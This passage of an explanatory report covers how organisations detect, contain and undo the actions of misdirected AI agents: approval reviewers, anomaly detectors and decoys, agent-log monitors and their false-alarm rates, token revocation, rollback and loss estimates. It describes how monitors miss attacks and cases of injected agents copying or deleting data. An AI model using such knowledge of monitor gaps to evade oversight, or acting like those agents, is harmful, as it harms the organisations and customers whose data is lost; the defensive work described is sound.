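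Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain, because after statistical adjustment the data were compatible with anything from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Half of the requests were unsafe, so these reviewers had far more reason to be alert than an employee who sees one bad request in a thousand, yet even in the best case they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe ones. If two people reviewed each request and their errors were independent, both would approve about 6 per cent of the unsafe requests, but their errors are unlikely to be independent when they read the same misleading request.

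Careful review is also too slow for an organisation to require for every action. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 requests would take more than nine hours to review.

An automated reviewer can take over much of the routine checking. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had asked for, and blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary ones. The reviewer is itself a language model, but it receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls, so text that a tool returns, where an injection would usually be, doesn't reach it directly. When it missed an action, it had usually classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. The system also halts the agent or calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session,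 which limits how often a misdirected agent can try again. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

That leaves people with few enough requests to read properly, as long as bulk work doesn't generate a request for every record. An employee who wants an agent to delete 300 duplicate customer records could approve the job once, after seeing the list and whether the deletions can be undone. The gateway would then have to limit the agent to those 300 records. In Hossain and colleagues' design, approval applies only to the exact action the reviewer saw, and the system checks again if the details change.

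## How soon can anomaly detection notice a misdirected agent?

Approval steps cover only the actions an organisation has chosen to review. Anomaly detection can cover the rest by flagging activity that departs from a learned or stated pattern of normal use. It can usually raise an alarm only after some harmful activity has occurred, so the most useful measure of a detector is how much harm happens before the alarm. Ransomware researchers have measured detectors this way for a decade.

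### Files lost before the alarm

Scaife, Carter and colleagues (2016), in *CryptoLock (and Drop It)*, described CryptoDrop, a program that watched how a user's documents changed instead of examining the software that changed them. It looked for three main signals:

- A file's type changed, for example from a Word document to unrecognisable data.
- The new version of a file had nothing in common with the old one.
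- A program wrote data that was more random than the data it had read.

CryptoDrop measured randomness as Shannon entropy:

e = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i. The result is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all 256 possible values are equally common. Encrypted data comes close to 8, but compressed formats such as PDF and .docx do too. CryptoDrop therefore treated an average increase of just 0.1 as suspicious.

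Each signal raised the program's score, and so did deleting many files or reading many types of file while writing only a few. If all three main signals appeared, the score jumped and the alarm threshold fell. When the score reached the threshold, CryptoDrop paused the program's disk access and asked the user whether to let it continue.

Scaife and colleagues collected 2,663 suspected ransomware samples, but only 492, from 14 families, actually attacked files. They ran each sample on a virtual machine with 5,099 documents. Their detector, CryptoDrop, stopped all 492, with a median loss of 10 files and a maximum of 33. One family did more damage than most because it started with the smallest files, and CryptoDrop's similarity measure doesn't work on files under 512 bytes. CryptoDrop also wrongly flagged one of 30 ordinary programs, the compression tool 7-zip. That is encouraging, but one error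 in 30 is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 17 per cent.

Newer detectors have been tested on more varied ransomware. *ranDecepter* (2025) reports no false alarms in a test with 1,134 samples from 30 families. The samples it took longest to recognise destroyed an average of seven files. Ahmed, Kim and colleagues (*DEFEAT*, 2026) tested 67 families and classified 99.2 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 91 to 93 per cent for three older detectors. Their method could in principle flag the first file that ransomware encrypts, but they ran the analysis afterwards on stored logs, so they did not measure how many files a user would lose.

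Their false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless groups of file operations they count. It was 0.53 per cent for all of them, but 28 per cent for the 956 that looked enough like encryption to pass a first filter. Programs that legitimately rewrite files are still hard to tell from ransomware.

### Ransomware in shared files

Ransomware on one employee's computer can also encrypt files on a shared server, and a detector that monitors only the server's own programs may miss the attack. Hatungimana, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *A Hybrid Framework For Crypto-Ransomware Detection In Enterprise Shared Storage*, therefore analysed the network traffic between the computer and the server. In their test, 99.64 per cent of alarms were real and the detector missed no ransomware. They report that it identified intrusions with 99.44 per cent accuracy before significant damage occurred, but the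 shared folder in the test held only 200 files.

Google Drive has a detector for shared files, which Google introduced as a beta in September 2025 (Google, 2025) and released fully the following March (Google, 2026). It scans files as they sync from a desktop computer to Drive. According to 9to5Google, it uses an AI model trained on millions of ransomware samples to look for attempts to encrypt or corrupt files in bulk. If it finds one, Drive pauses syncing and alerts the user and the administrators. The pause protects the shared copies even if the files on the computer are already damaged. The user can also restore many files to earlier versions at once.

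Google said the released version detected 14 times as many infections as the beta. The announcement doesn't include how many files users lost before the pause or how often the alarm was false. A user who sees a false alarm can click "I recognize this file" and keep working, but this turns off detection for that account for 24 hours, according to Google's *Detect ransomware and recover files in Drive for desktop*.

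The scan runs when a desktop syncs, so an agent that edits documents in Drive through a connector would probably not trigger it. None of these detectors would flag the support agent reading 40,000 case files either, because reading does not change a file. To detect bulk reading, an organisation has to monitor accounts as well as files.

### Baselines for each account

User-behaviour analytics learns what is normal for each account and scores departures from it. Suppose a support employee opens an average of 60 case files a day, with a standard deviation of 15. The score for a day with x files could be:

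z = (x − 60) / 15

A day with 150 files scores 6, which would be extremely unusual. The system then compares the employee with peers. If everyone on the support team opened about 150 files because a product had failed, the employee's day was normal.

One odd event is rarely enough for an alarm, so the system combines several into a risk score. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, uses this rule:

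new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − w)

Each signal has a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower if the rule behind it fires often. The risk halves every six hours. Two signals with a weight of 0.5 in quick succession raise the risk to 0.75, above the alarm threshold of 0.7. A signal with an initial score of 0.9 from a rule that fires 30 times a day has a weight of only 0.225, so it would take five such signals in quick succession to cross the threshold.

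Many studies test such systems on the CERT Insider Threat Dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), version r4.2 records 32.8 million activities at a company with 1,000 employees, including 7,316 abnormal activities that experts planted among 70 of the employees. On this version, Canale's baselines found 89 per cent of the attacks but raised 291 false alarms a day. Combining the signals cut false alarms to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day, but also cut detection to 46 or 47 per cent. A set of fixed rules in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) raised 0.42 false alarms a day but detected almost nothing.

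That last study wrongly describes CERT as a real company's data. The dataset is synthetic, as *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) makes clear. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that CERT covers a narrow range of behaviour and contains no Slack threads, tickets or pull requests, which make up much of a modern workspace. A detector that does well on CERT has recognised the kinds of misconduct that the dataset's designers thought of. In their simulated company, 7 per cent of employees misbehave, presumably far more than in most real ones.

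Results on real logs can be much worse. Canale also used 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which authorised testers posed as attackers. The baselines flagged first-time combinations of user and machine 32,000 times a day, and Canale's systems found the testers only once within the number of alarms that analysts could handle. These logs came from one source and lacked the tables that link accounts to people and devices, so a company with fuller records might do better. Still, in cases like WorkOS, an alarm five days before the bulk copying would have helped only if someone had picked out the agent's first use of the tool from all the other first uses.

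### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organisation's staff and agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones would raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about 10 would be real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 84 hours of work a day.

In general, if π is the harmful share of what the detector examines, c the share of harmful cases it catches and f its false-alarm rate, then:

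share of alarms that are real = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

Because so few actions are harmful, the false-alarm rate f affects the share of alarms that are real far more than the detection rate c does. Raising c from 99 to 100 per cent would add one real alarm every ten days. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of its original value.

Grouping actions into sessions can help. Suppose the million actions form 20,000 sessions of 50, and the 10 harmful ones fall in two of these:

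| What the detector does | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each action | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Judges each session as a whole, with the same error rates | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Flags a session if any action in it looks wrong | 2 | 976 | 0.2% |

The last method fails because each harmless session has 50 chances to cause an alarm, so about 4.9 per cent of harmless sessions (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) will cause one. Grouping therefore works only if the detector combines the evidence from the whole session.

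Canale measured the benefit in a simulated company with 200 employees and about 415,000 logged events a day. With a limit of 10 false alarms a day, baselines that alerted on single signals found 7 per cent of attacks. Combining signals about the same person, device or service found 49 per cent. Adding better-tuned rules and links between related accounts raised this to 71 per cent. The simulation had unusually complete logs, so these figures are best cases. The complete system found 88 per cent of attacks of the types its rules were tuned for, but only 17 per cent of other types.

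A language model can sort the remaining alarms, but it makes serious mistakes. In one of Canale's tests, models removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms but also lost 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks that the system had found, by dismissing every alarm for them. They lost fewer when a fixed policy sent the riskiest alarms straight to analysts. With that policy, Google's Gemini 4 lost no attacks in the first three simulations and four in the next three.

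### Decoy files and credentials

A decoy is a file or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) explains that normal work never alters a decoy file, so any change to it is a clear sign of an attack. The false-alarm rate is therefore close to zero, however much ordinary activity surrounds the decoy.

The delay depends on how soon the agent opens a decoy. Suppose the support agent reads all 40,000 case files in random order, and staff have hidden d decoys among them. The decoys divide the real files into d + 1 stretches of equal average length, so the agent reads an average of 40,000/(d + 1) real files before it opens a decoy. That is 400 files with 99 decoys, or just under seven minutes at one file a second, and 100 files with 399 decoys. But if an attacker wants only five particular files, the agent will probably never open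 a decoy.

Tests with ransomware show similar delays. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Machine Learning Based File Trap Selection Methods* (2024) compared ways of choosing where to put decoys, and average losses ranged from 90 to 250 files. The two most destructive families encrypted more than 500 of 20,558 files before the alarm stopped them. CryptoDrop's median loss was much lower, but it was tested on older ransomware.

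An assistant that searches every file it can open may open a decoy while answering an innocent question and set off a false alarm. Leaving decoys out of the search index would prevent this, but it would also hide them from a misdirected agent that finds files by searching. Decoy credentials largely avoid the problem, because the alarm can go off when someone uses the credential rather than when an agent reads it. If the agent at PocketOS had found a decoy token first, its attempt to use the token would have alerted staff and deleted nothing.

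### What is normal for an agent?

An employee's habits change slowly, but an agent may summarise contracts in the morning and clean up customer records in the afternoon. If it reads 500 files in ten minutes, it may be preparing a quarterly review or copying the files for an attacker. A baseline of normal activity broad enough to include the review would also include the theft.

Shared accounts make the baseline even less useful. In the permission-graph example, the support agent used an account that was also used to produce monthly finance reports. Opening payroll data would be normal for that account at the end of the month, so comparing activity with the baseline would not reveal that the support agent had opened it.

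Even a perfect record of behaviour may not show who or what is acting. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that employees run without permission, compared an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections. The two differed only in the remote service they contacted, so a rule based on behaviour alone had to flag both or neither. The study concludes that organisations should ask whether they have authorised the tool.

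But agents also provide evidence that human insiders don't, since a person seldom has a written task for each hour of work, let alone a complete record of how they carried it out. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and describes systems that record each tool call with its input, result, timing and permissions. Some detectors learn from earlier runs what normal logs look like, and others compare the agent's actions with its assigned task.

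If the support agent's task is to answer a complaint from client 17, it has little reason to open client 18's file, and a detector could flag the first time it does. But when a rule is that clear, the organisation may as well enforce it as a permission and prevent the read. Anomaly detection is more useful for tasks whose limits nobody can write down beforehand.

An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considered anomaly detection the best available approach to threats that nobody has seen before. Other interviews for the study suggested that human-written descriptions of known attacks had historically worked better.

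### Tests on agent logs

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built *TraceAegis*, a detector that learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls and the conditions for each step. A hospital agent, for example, should analyse a patient's symptoms before choosing a department, and should not send someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic. They tested it on that agent and a procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal records for each. With the two best language models, it caught 93 to 97 per cent of the abnormal records, and 93 to 97 per cent of its alarms were correct. With the weakest model, about a quarter of the alarms were false. In a trial at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies.

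In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on logs from two benchmarks. On RAS-Eval, the detector with the fewest false alarms caught 93 per cent of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of normal ones. On ATBench, where sessions were shorter and attacks subtler, the same method caught 64 per cent and wrongly flagged 27 per cent.

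The detectors needed the content of the calls to work well. A detector given only tool names, response lengths and a code derived from the inputs had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.92 for one that was also given the content. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Logging this content creates another store of sensitive data that the organisation has to protect.

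These error rates look tolerable until attacks are rare. About half of the records in Liu and colleagues' test were abnormal, which implies a false-alarm rate of around 3 per cent for their best result with the hospital agent. The formula for the share of real alarms then gives:

| Test | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms if 2% of sessions are attacks | Real alarms if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
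| Hospital agent | 96% | 3% | 37% | 3% |
| RAS-Eval | 93% | 7% | 21% | 1% |
| ATBench | 64% | 27% | 5% | 0.2% |

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven earlier evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the mixed test sets. None checked how results would change if attacks were rarer. In the paper's own tests, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one when 2 per cent of sessions were attacks. That figure also depended heavily on how many normal sessions looked suspicious.

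A second problem is that a detector may not work in a new setting. In one study, none of the detectors trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. One of the same designs had scored 0.996 when trained and tested on the second benchmark alone, evidently because it had learned that benchmark's peculiarities, such as the fixed wording of its attacks. A company that buys a detector trained on other organisations' logs should therefore test it on its own logs.

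A monitor that relied on the declared task did transfer. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, which gives a language model the original request and a record of the agent's steps. The model judges whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. Without training on either benchmark, AlignmentCheck reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the second. This is good evidence that the task is a better reference than past behaviour. But if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, only 9.6 per cent of the monitor's alarms would be real with its standard rule for raising alarms and an openly available model. An organisation would have to adjust the rule, and would probably then miss more attacks.

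Few of these results include the measure that CryptoDrop's designers used. Zavrak and Abbasi and colleagues scored sessions after they had ended, too late to prevent any harm the agent did during them. AlignmentCheck judges each action against the ones before it, so it could raise an alarm earlier, but its AUROC doesn't show how many records an agent would read or messages it would send before the alarm.

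A running count is cruder but faster. Suppose an organisation flags the support agent when it opens more than 60 case files in an hour. If the agent opens one file a second, the 61st file triggers the alarm after about a minute. If an analyst takes half an hour to respond, the agent reads another 1,800. If the alarm came the next day, the agent would already have read all 40,000 files, even though a day is far shorter than the 67 days that organisations in Ponemon's study took on average to contain an insider incident.

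## How is an agent stopped, its access withdrawn and its work undone?

After an alarm, staff have to end the harmful activity and then repair the damage. *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook* (Nakash, 2026) describes containment as revoking the agent's access, not as isolating a machine or suspending a user. Disconnecting the machine from the network, the usual first step with an infected computer, achieves little if the agent runs on a supplier's servers and reaches the company's records through connectors.

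A full response has seven steps:

1. Halt the running task.
2. Stop the agent from getting new tokens.
3. Revoke the tokens it already has.
4. Stop any work it has delegated or scheduled.
5. Quarantine what it wrote.
6. Trace who or what acted on that material.
7. Restore the affected data and services.

The first four are urgent because harm can continue through any that staff leave out. According to Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a competent team can contain an agent in minutes but needs longer to work out what the agent did beforehand.

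### Halting the agent and revoking its tokens

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations. A token may remain valid at another service after a task ends, and revoking a token does not stop work already under way.

Revocation can also take effect late. Many tokens contain an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. A service can check both without contacting the issuer, which is fast, but it may then keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

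Suppose the support agent gets a 60-minute token at 10:00. A thief copies the token and the longer-lived credential that the agent uses to renew it, and starts reading one case file a second at 10:05. Staff respond at 10:12:

| What staff do at 10:12 | When the reading stops | Files read |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent only | About 21:12, when no files remain | 40,000 |
| Halt it and block new tokens | 11:00 | 3,300 |
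| The same, if tokens last five minutes | 10:15 | 600 |
| Halt it, block new tokens and make the file store reject the current one | 10:12 | 420 |

If staff block new tokens at a random moment, the agent's current token stays valid for an average of 30 minutes if tokens last 60 minutes, and two and a half minutes if they last five. However, an agent with five-minute tokens must renew them 12 times an hour and stops working if the issuer is unavailable. For sensitive data, it may be better to have the service check every request with the issuer, or to let staff block the agent's account at the service itself.

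Stopping an agent and withdrawing its access does not cancel a job that a service has already accepted. If the agent requests an export of all the case files at 10:11, the file store may check the token once and then run the export for 20 minutes, so somebody has to cancel the export itself. NHIMG, a trade group concerned with software identities, warns that stored tokens, access granted to other services and queued tool calls can all remain after an agent is deleted.

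Staff need a list of everything the agent has set up, including sub-agents, scheduled tasks, shared links and mail-forwarding rules. A forwarding rule could keep sending an employee's mail to an outsider for months after the agent is stopped and its tokens are revoked.

Responders also need evidence, and shutting down an agent's process may erase the only copy of its working text, whereas pausing the agent preserves it. But a team facing bulk copying should stop the agent first if saving that text would take more than a few seconds. The other records may be spread across login, application and suppliers' logs. Nakash advises collecting them early because the organisation may not control how long suppliers keep them.

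### When other teams depend on the agent

Stopping an agent can disrupt more work than suspending an employee, because the agent may serve several teams and other software may use its account. Disabling the support agent's shared account, for example, would also stop the monthly finance reports. Staff who know this may hesitate to disable it while the harm continues.

OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest affected authority and then checking that the related work has stopped. This is practical only if each agent has its own identity and each connector its own token. Staff could then withdraw the refund tool and still let the agent quote help articles to customers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes other measures short of shutdown, such as pausing the agent, narrowing its permissions or referring its next action to a person.

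Staff can also stop too few copies of an agent. An email that misdirected one employee's copy of an assistant may have reached other copies too, so responders should find the text that caused the problem and pause every copy that has read it. Each team also needs a way to work without the agent, which means keeping people who still know how to do tasks such as issuing a refund by hand.

### Quarantining and tracing the agent's work

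A halted agent's notes, files and messages can still mislead people and other agents. Kovrr's containment steps include making the vector store (a database that agents search by meaning) read-only. This prevents new false entries, but other agents can still read the old ones, so staff should also hide everything the agent wrote after the first harmful action.

Staff trace the consequences by starting from each item the agent wrote and using the logs to find who or what opened it and what happened next. Suppose the agent changed 40 customers' balances, and a billing program sent 12 wrong invoices before anyone noticed. After restoring the balances, staff must still correct the 12 invoices, which they can find only if the billing program recorded the balance it used for each one.

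Few systems keep such records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the research it covered. Most of the systems could not identify which decisions had relied on a bad record, so a team that found the record would not know what else to repair.

### Effects that staff can reverse

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or agent doing the repair must already have permission to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

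Edits to internal documents often meet all three, because many file systems keep earlier versions. The difficulty is that colleagues may have edited the same document since. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit on four sample files:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole earlier file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Merge the versions |
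|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Undoes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Leaves the file for a person to fix |

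The results were the same for all four files. With Git, a system for tracking changes to code, the result was worse because the usual undo command removed a colleague's later change from the project's current history and left the agent's change in place. In a shared workspace, a drill or product test that checks only whether the old version came back would pass even if work had been lost.

A deletion is easiest to reverse if the system delays it, as Railway now does. Once the delay ends, recovery depends on backups.

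### Payments, messages and disclosures

Banks can sometimes return a payment if they act before the recipient moves the money. At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026) gives recovery rates for an insurer's fraud claims in 2024 and 2025. Some money came back in 70 per cent of cases that clients reported within three days, 53 per cent of those reported after four to 14 days and about 28 per cent of later ones. Only one victim in five recovered everything in 2025. Cases that clients notice quickly may be easier in other ways too, so speed may not explain the whole difference. The odds should be better when an agent accidentally pays a regular supplier twice, because the payer can ask the supplier to return the money and the supplier usually has a reason to do so.

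A sent message is even harder to undo. Staff can delete it from colleagues' mailboxes and send a correction to outsiders, but people may remember what they have already read. After a disclosure, the organisation can replace exposed passwords and tokens, warn the people affected and ask the recipient to delete the data. Of these steps, only replacing the credentials reliably reduces the danger.

Backups do little about stolen data, as ransomware cases show. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 800 incidents that the security firm S-RM handled in 2025. In the ransomware cases, 69 per cent of victims had mostly viable means of restoring their systems, but 80 per cent of cases involved data theft. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 victims, found both encryption and theft in only 16 per cent of attacks.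 That figure may be lower because the survey included many attacks that victims had stopped early, while organisations tend to call in a firm like S-RM when the damage is serious. Some victims may also never discover a theft.

### Backups under separate credentials

Attackers go after backups because a victim who can restore has less reason to pay. Research by Veeam, which sells backup software, found that 89 per cent of ransomware attacks in the previous year targeted backup storage, according to Computer Weekly. In Veeam's *Cyber Resilience Strategies*, an employee puts the figure at 96 per cent and says attackers got into the backups 66 per cent of the time. According to both sources, attackers altered or deleted about a third of the backups, though the second figure may be a third of only those they got into, or about 22 per cent of the total. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups in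 Mandiant's 2025 cases systematically attacked backups and login systems to prevent recovery.

Many ransomware victims recover some data, but using backups doesn't seem to guarantee full recovery. In Sophos' survey, 66 per cent of organisations with encrypted data used backups to restore it, 48 per cent paid a ransom and only 2 per cent got nothing back. Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026) found that 28 per cent of ransomware victims recovered fully, while 44 per cent recovered less than three quarters of the affected data.

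A misdirected agent can destroy backups even outside a ransomware attack, as one did at PocketOS. Cohesity's *REDLab Threat Intelligence Report* recommends that no account reachable from the working systems should be able to delete backups or shorten their retention period. None of the ransomware Cohesity studied altered its immutable backups, which nobody can change before a set date. Cohesity sells such storage, but the reasons for restricting access to backups don't depend on its data. An organisation can check its exposure by searching its permission graph for any path from an agent to the backup system's controls.

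Keeping backups under separate credentials does not guarantee a good copy. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Trends* describes attackers who changed backup schedules and settings in ways that might stay hidden until someone tried to restore. If an agent has been corrupting records for 45 days and the organisation keeps backups for 30, every copy contains some of the errors. The newest copy may also be intact but wrong to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a saved state containing a document that has already failed its checks.

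Staff may not be able to restore over the damaged systems straight away, and would then need somewhere else to restore to. According to Veeam figures in Rough Draft Atlanta's *The 2024-2025 Ransomware Surge* (2025), insurers, lawyers, police or forensic investigators kept organisations from immediately wiping an average of 31 per cent of their infrastructure. Staff can use an isolated environment to check that a restored copy doesn't bring the problem back, but only 37 per cent of organisations used one during recovery.

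Staff usually restore login systems first because everything else depends on them, then the main records, and then the programs that read those records. They should restart the agent last, with new access tokens, after removing the text that misdirected it. Otherwise it may read the same text and repeat the damage.

### Undo features for agents

Software can automate some of this. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's working text from the changes it makes to the outside world. A system can always roll back the text by cutting it short, but it can roll back the outside changes only in part.

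Frequent snapshots now add little to an agent's running time. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the state of an agent's sandbox after every tool call. In a test with nine administration tasks, the system added 1 per cent to running time, while full snapshots added 20 per cent. On 16 software-building tasks, it added under 3 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for full snapshots.

Restoring a full snapshot, like restoring a whole file, can erase later valid changes. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested ways to undo one change to an agent's harness after a later, valid change. Full snapshots preserved the later change in none of 300 tasks. Saving only the values each action touched worked best, provided the system knew exactly which values those were.

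For outside effects, researchers have borrowed a method from databases called compensation, in which a new action offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a charge. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such designs, neither of which could compensate for a leaked file. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions, which a separate undo agent can reverse.

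These designs have not reached the products people use. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined public evidence on 38 agent products and 12 research systems up to November 2026. None of the products could compensate for effects in outside systems. Hapuarachchi also found 128 reports of people relying on the products' recovery features in real work:

| Feature | Reports | Full recoveries |
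|---|---|---|
| Resume from a saved point | 27 | 1 |
| Undo or rollback | 15 | 1 |
| Logs used for repair | 25 | 7 |
| All features, including others | 128 | 19 |

Of the 128 attempts to recover work, 54 succeeded in part, 45 failed and 10 had unclear results. One person's undo command removed a bad edit along with their own unsaved work. In another case, the command reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. These counts don't give a failure rate, since 98 of the reports rest only on posts to GitHub's issue pages, where people go to report problems. But logs never failed outright, which suggests that a good record of what the agent did may be more useful than an undo command.

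### Automatic shutdown

Waiting for a person to respond can allow more damage, such as the 1,800 extra files the support agent would read in half an hour. Automatic shutdown avoids that delay, but the session-based detector in the earlier example raised ten false alarms for every real one. If each needless shutdown costs $2,000 in lost work, automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $20,000 of harm per real incident. If the system only blocks exports and outside email for 15 minutes, at a cost of perhaps $50, that threshold falls to $500.

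This favours automating small, reversible measures and leaving a complete shutdown to people. OpenAI likewise limits automatic responses to containment actions that the organisation has approved beforehand and whose effects are well bounded. Automating a complete shutdown also creates a security risk, because an outsider who learns what triggers it could use it to disable a service that customers need.

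People then have to be available at night and on weekends, when two thirds of the attacks by Akira, the ransomware group behind most of At-Bay's 2025 surge, took place. In one case At-Bay describes, an attack began at 2:10 a.m. and the company's monitoring team cut off the stolen credentials within 15 minutes. At-Bay sells that service and chose the example, but it shows that people can respond quickly at that hour. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* found that delays in calling in professional responders gave attackers more time to expand their access. Whoever is on duty therefore needs permission to stop an agent without first finding its owner.

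### What a drill should measure

A written plan is weak evidence that staff can carry it out. In a survey by Veeam (2025), 98 per cent of organisations had a ransomware plan, but only 44 per cent included checks of their backups and 30 per cent a chain of command. In its 2026 survey, 90 per cent were confident of recovering within their target times, which seems optimistic given that only 28 per cent of victims recovered fully.

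OpenAI recommends drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The organisation can plant harmless test material beforehand, so that it knows the right answers:

| Planted or recorded beforehand | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A copy of the agent's token, held by a tester | Time until every service rejects it |
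| A sub-agent, a scheduled task and a long export | How many still run after staff declare the agent stopped |
| A false note that other agents read | Share of those readers that staff find |
| 50 altered test records, some with later valid edits | Share restored correctly, and later edits lost |
| Other teams' normal use of the agent | Hours of needed service lost |

Timing for the first measure should start at the first simulated harmful action rather than at the alarm, so that it includes the time before anyone noticed a problem. Staff should also restore from a real backup, because a report that a backup finished doesn't show that anyone can use it. At least one drill should be unannounced and outside office hours, because a team that knows the date will have the right people waiting.

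## How large a loss should an organisation expect, and which controls reduce it most?

A permission graph shows what an agent can reach, and a drill shows how long staff take to stop it. An organisation can combine these with a few costs to roughly estimate the loss from one incident.

### The loss from one incident

If an agent copies records, the estimate is:

loss = F + c × min(R, N)

F is the fixed cost of responding, such as fees for investigators and lawyers. R is the number of records the agent can reach, and N is the number it has time to take before someone stops it. The number of records taken is the smaller of R and N. Each record taken adds a cost c, such as the cost of notifying the customer it describes.

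Take an invented company whose agent can reach 200,000 records and reads 20 a second. Staff need eight hours to stop it, each record costs $5 and the fixed cost is $150,000. Eight hours would be enough for 576,000 records, so the agent takes all 200,000 and the loss is $1.15 million. The company could divide its records so that the agent reaches only 20,000, limit reading to 60 records a minute with a burst of 100, or stop the agent sooner:

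| Controls | Records taken | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Stop after four hours | 200,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Rate limit | 28,900 | $294,500 |
| Segmentation | 20,000 | $250,000 |
| Stop after ten minutes | 12,000 | $210,000 |
| Segmentation and rate limit | 20,000 | $250,000 |
| Segmentation and ten-minute stop | 12,000 | $210,000 |
| Rate limit and ten-minute stop | 700 | $153,500 |
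| All three (with the ten-minute stop) | 700 | $153,500 |

Halving the time to stop the agent doesn't reduce the loss, because the agent runs out of records after 2 hours and 47 minutes. Until staff can respond faster than that, only the number of reachable records affects the loss. Once the company has segmented its records, staff would have to stop the agent within 16 minutes and 40 seconds to reduce the loss further. The rate limit would reduce the loss more than segmentation if staff stopped the agent within about five and a half hours, but not if they took eight hours.

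If the alarm works, segmentation adds nothing to the other two controls in the table. If nobody notices for five days, an agent reading 60 records a minute can take all 200,000, or only 20,000 if its access is segmented. The company would lose $1.15 million with the rate limit alone and $250,000 with segmentation.

With all three controls in place, fixed costs make up 98 per cent of the remaining loss. Better segmentation or a faster stop could save at most another $3,500, so the company would do better to make incidents rarer or cheaper to investigate.

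### Destroyed records and yearly losses

For destructive acts, the formula needs another term:

loss = F + c × min(R, N) + d × u × M

M is the number of records the agent destroys or corrupts, u is the share that staff cannot restore, and d is the cost of losing one permanently. Suppose the agent deletes all 200,000 records with one command without copying any, staff can't restore 10 per cent of them, and each lost record costs $20. The loss is $150,000 + $20 × 20,000, or $550,000. Backups under separate credentials might cut the unrestorable share to 0.5 per cent and the loss to $170,000. Segmentation alone, by limiting the agent to 20,000 records, would cut the loss to $190,000. The rate limit and the ten-minute stop would not reduce the loss from a single command like the one at PocketOS.

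Downtime may cost more than the lost records, so a company that depends on those records should add the hours of interruption multiplied by the cost per hour to its loss estimate. In Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study*, an analysis of American cyber insurance claims, business interruption appeared in about 10 per cent of claims but accounted for about 22 per cent of the costs.

The company estimates its yearly loss by multiplying the average loss per incident by the average number of incidents a year. Insurers do the same, and Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) calls frequency and severity the fundamental components of their loss costs. At one copying incident every ten years, the invented company would lose an average of $115,000 a year without controls and $25,000 with segmentation. A better model that halved the number of incidents would cut the average only to $57,500. To match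 segmentation, the model would have to cut incidents by 78 per cent.

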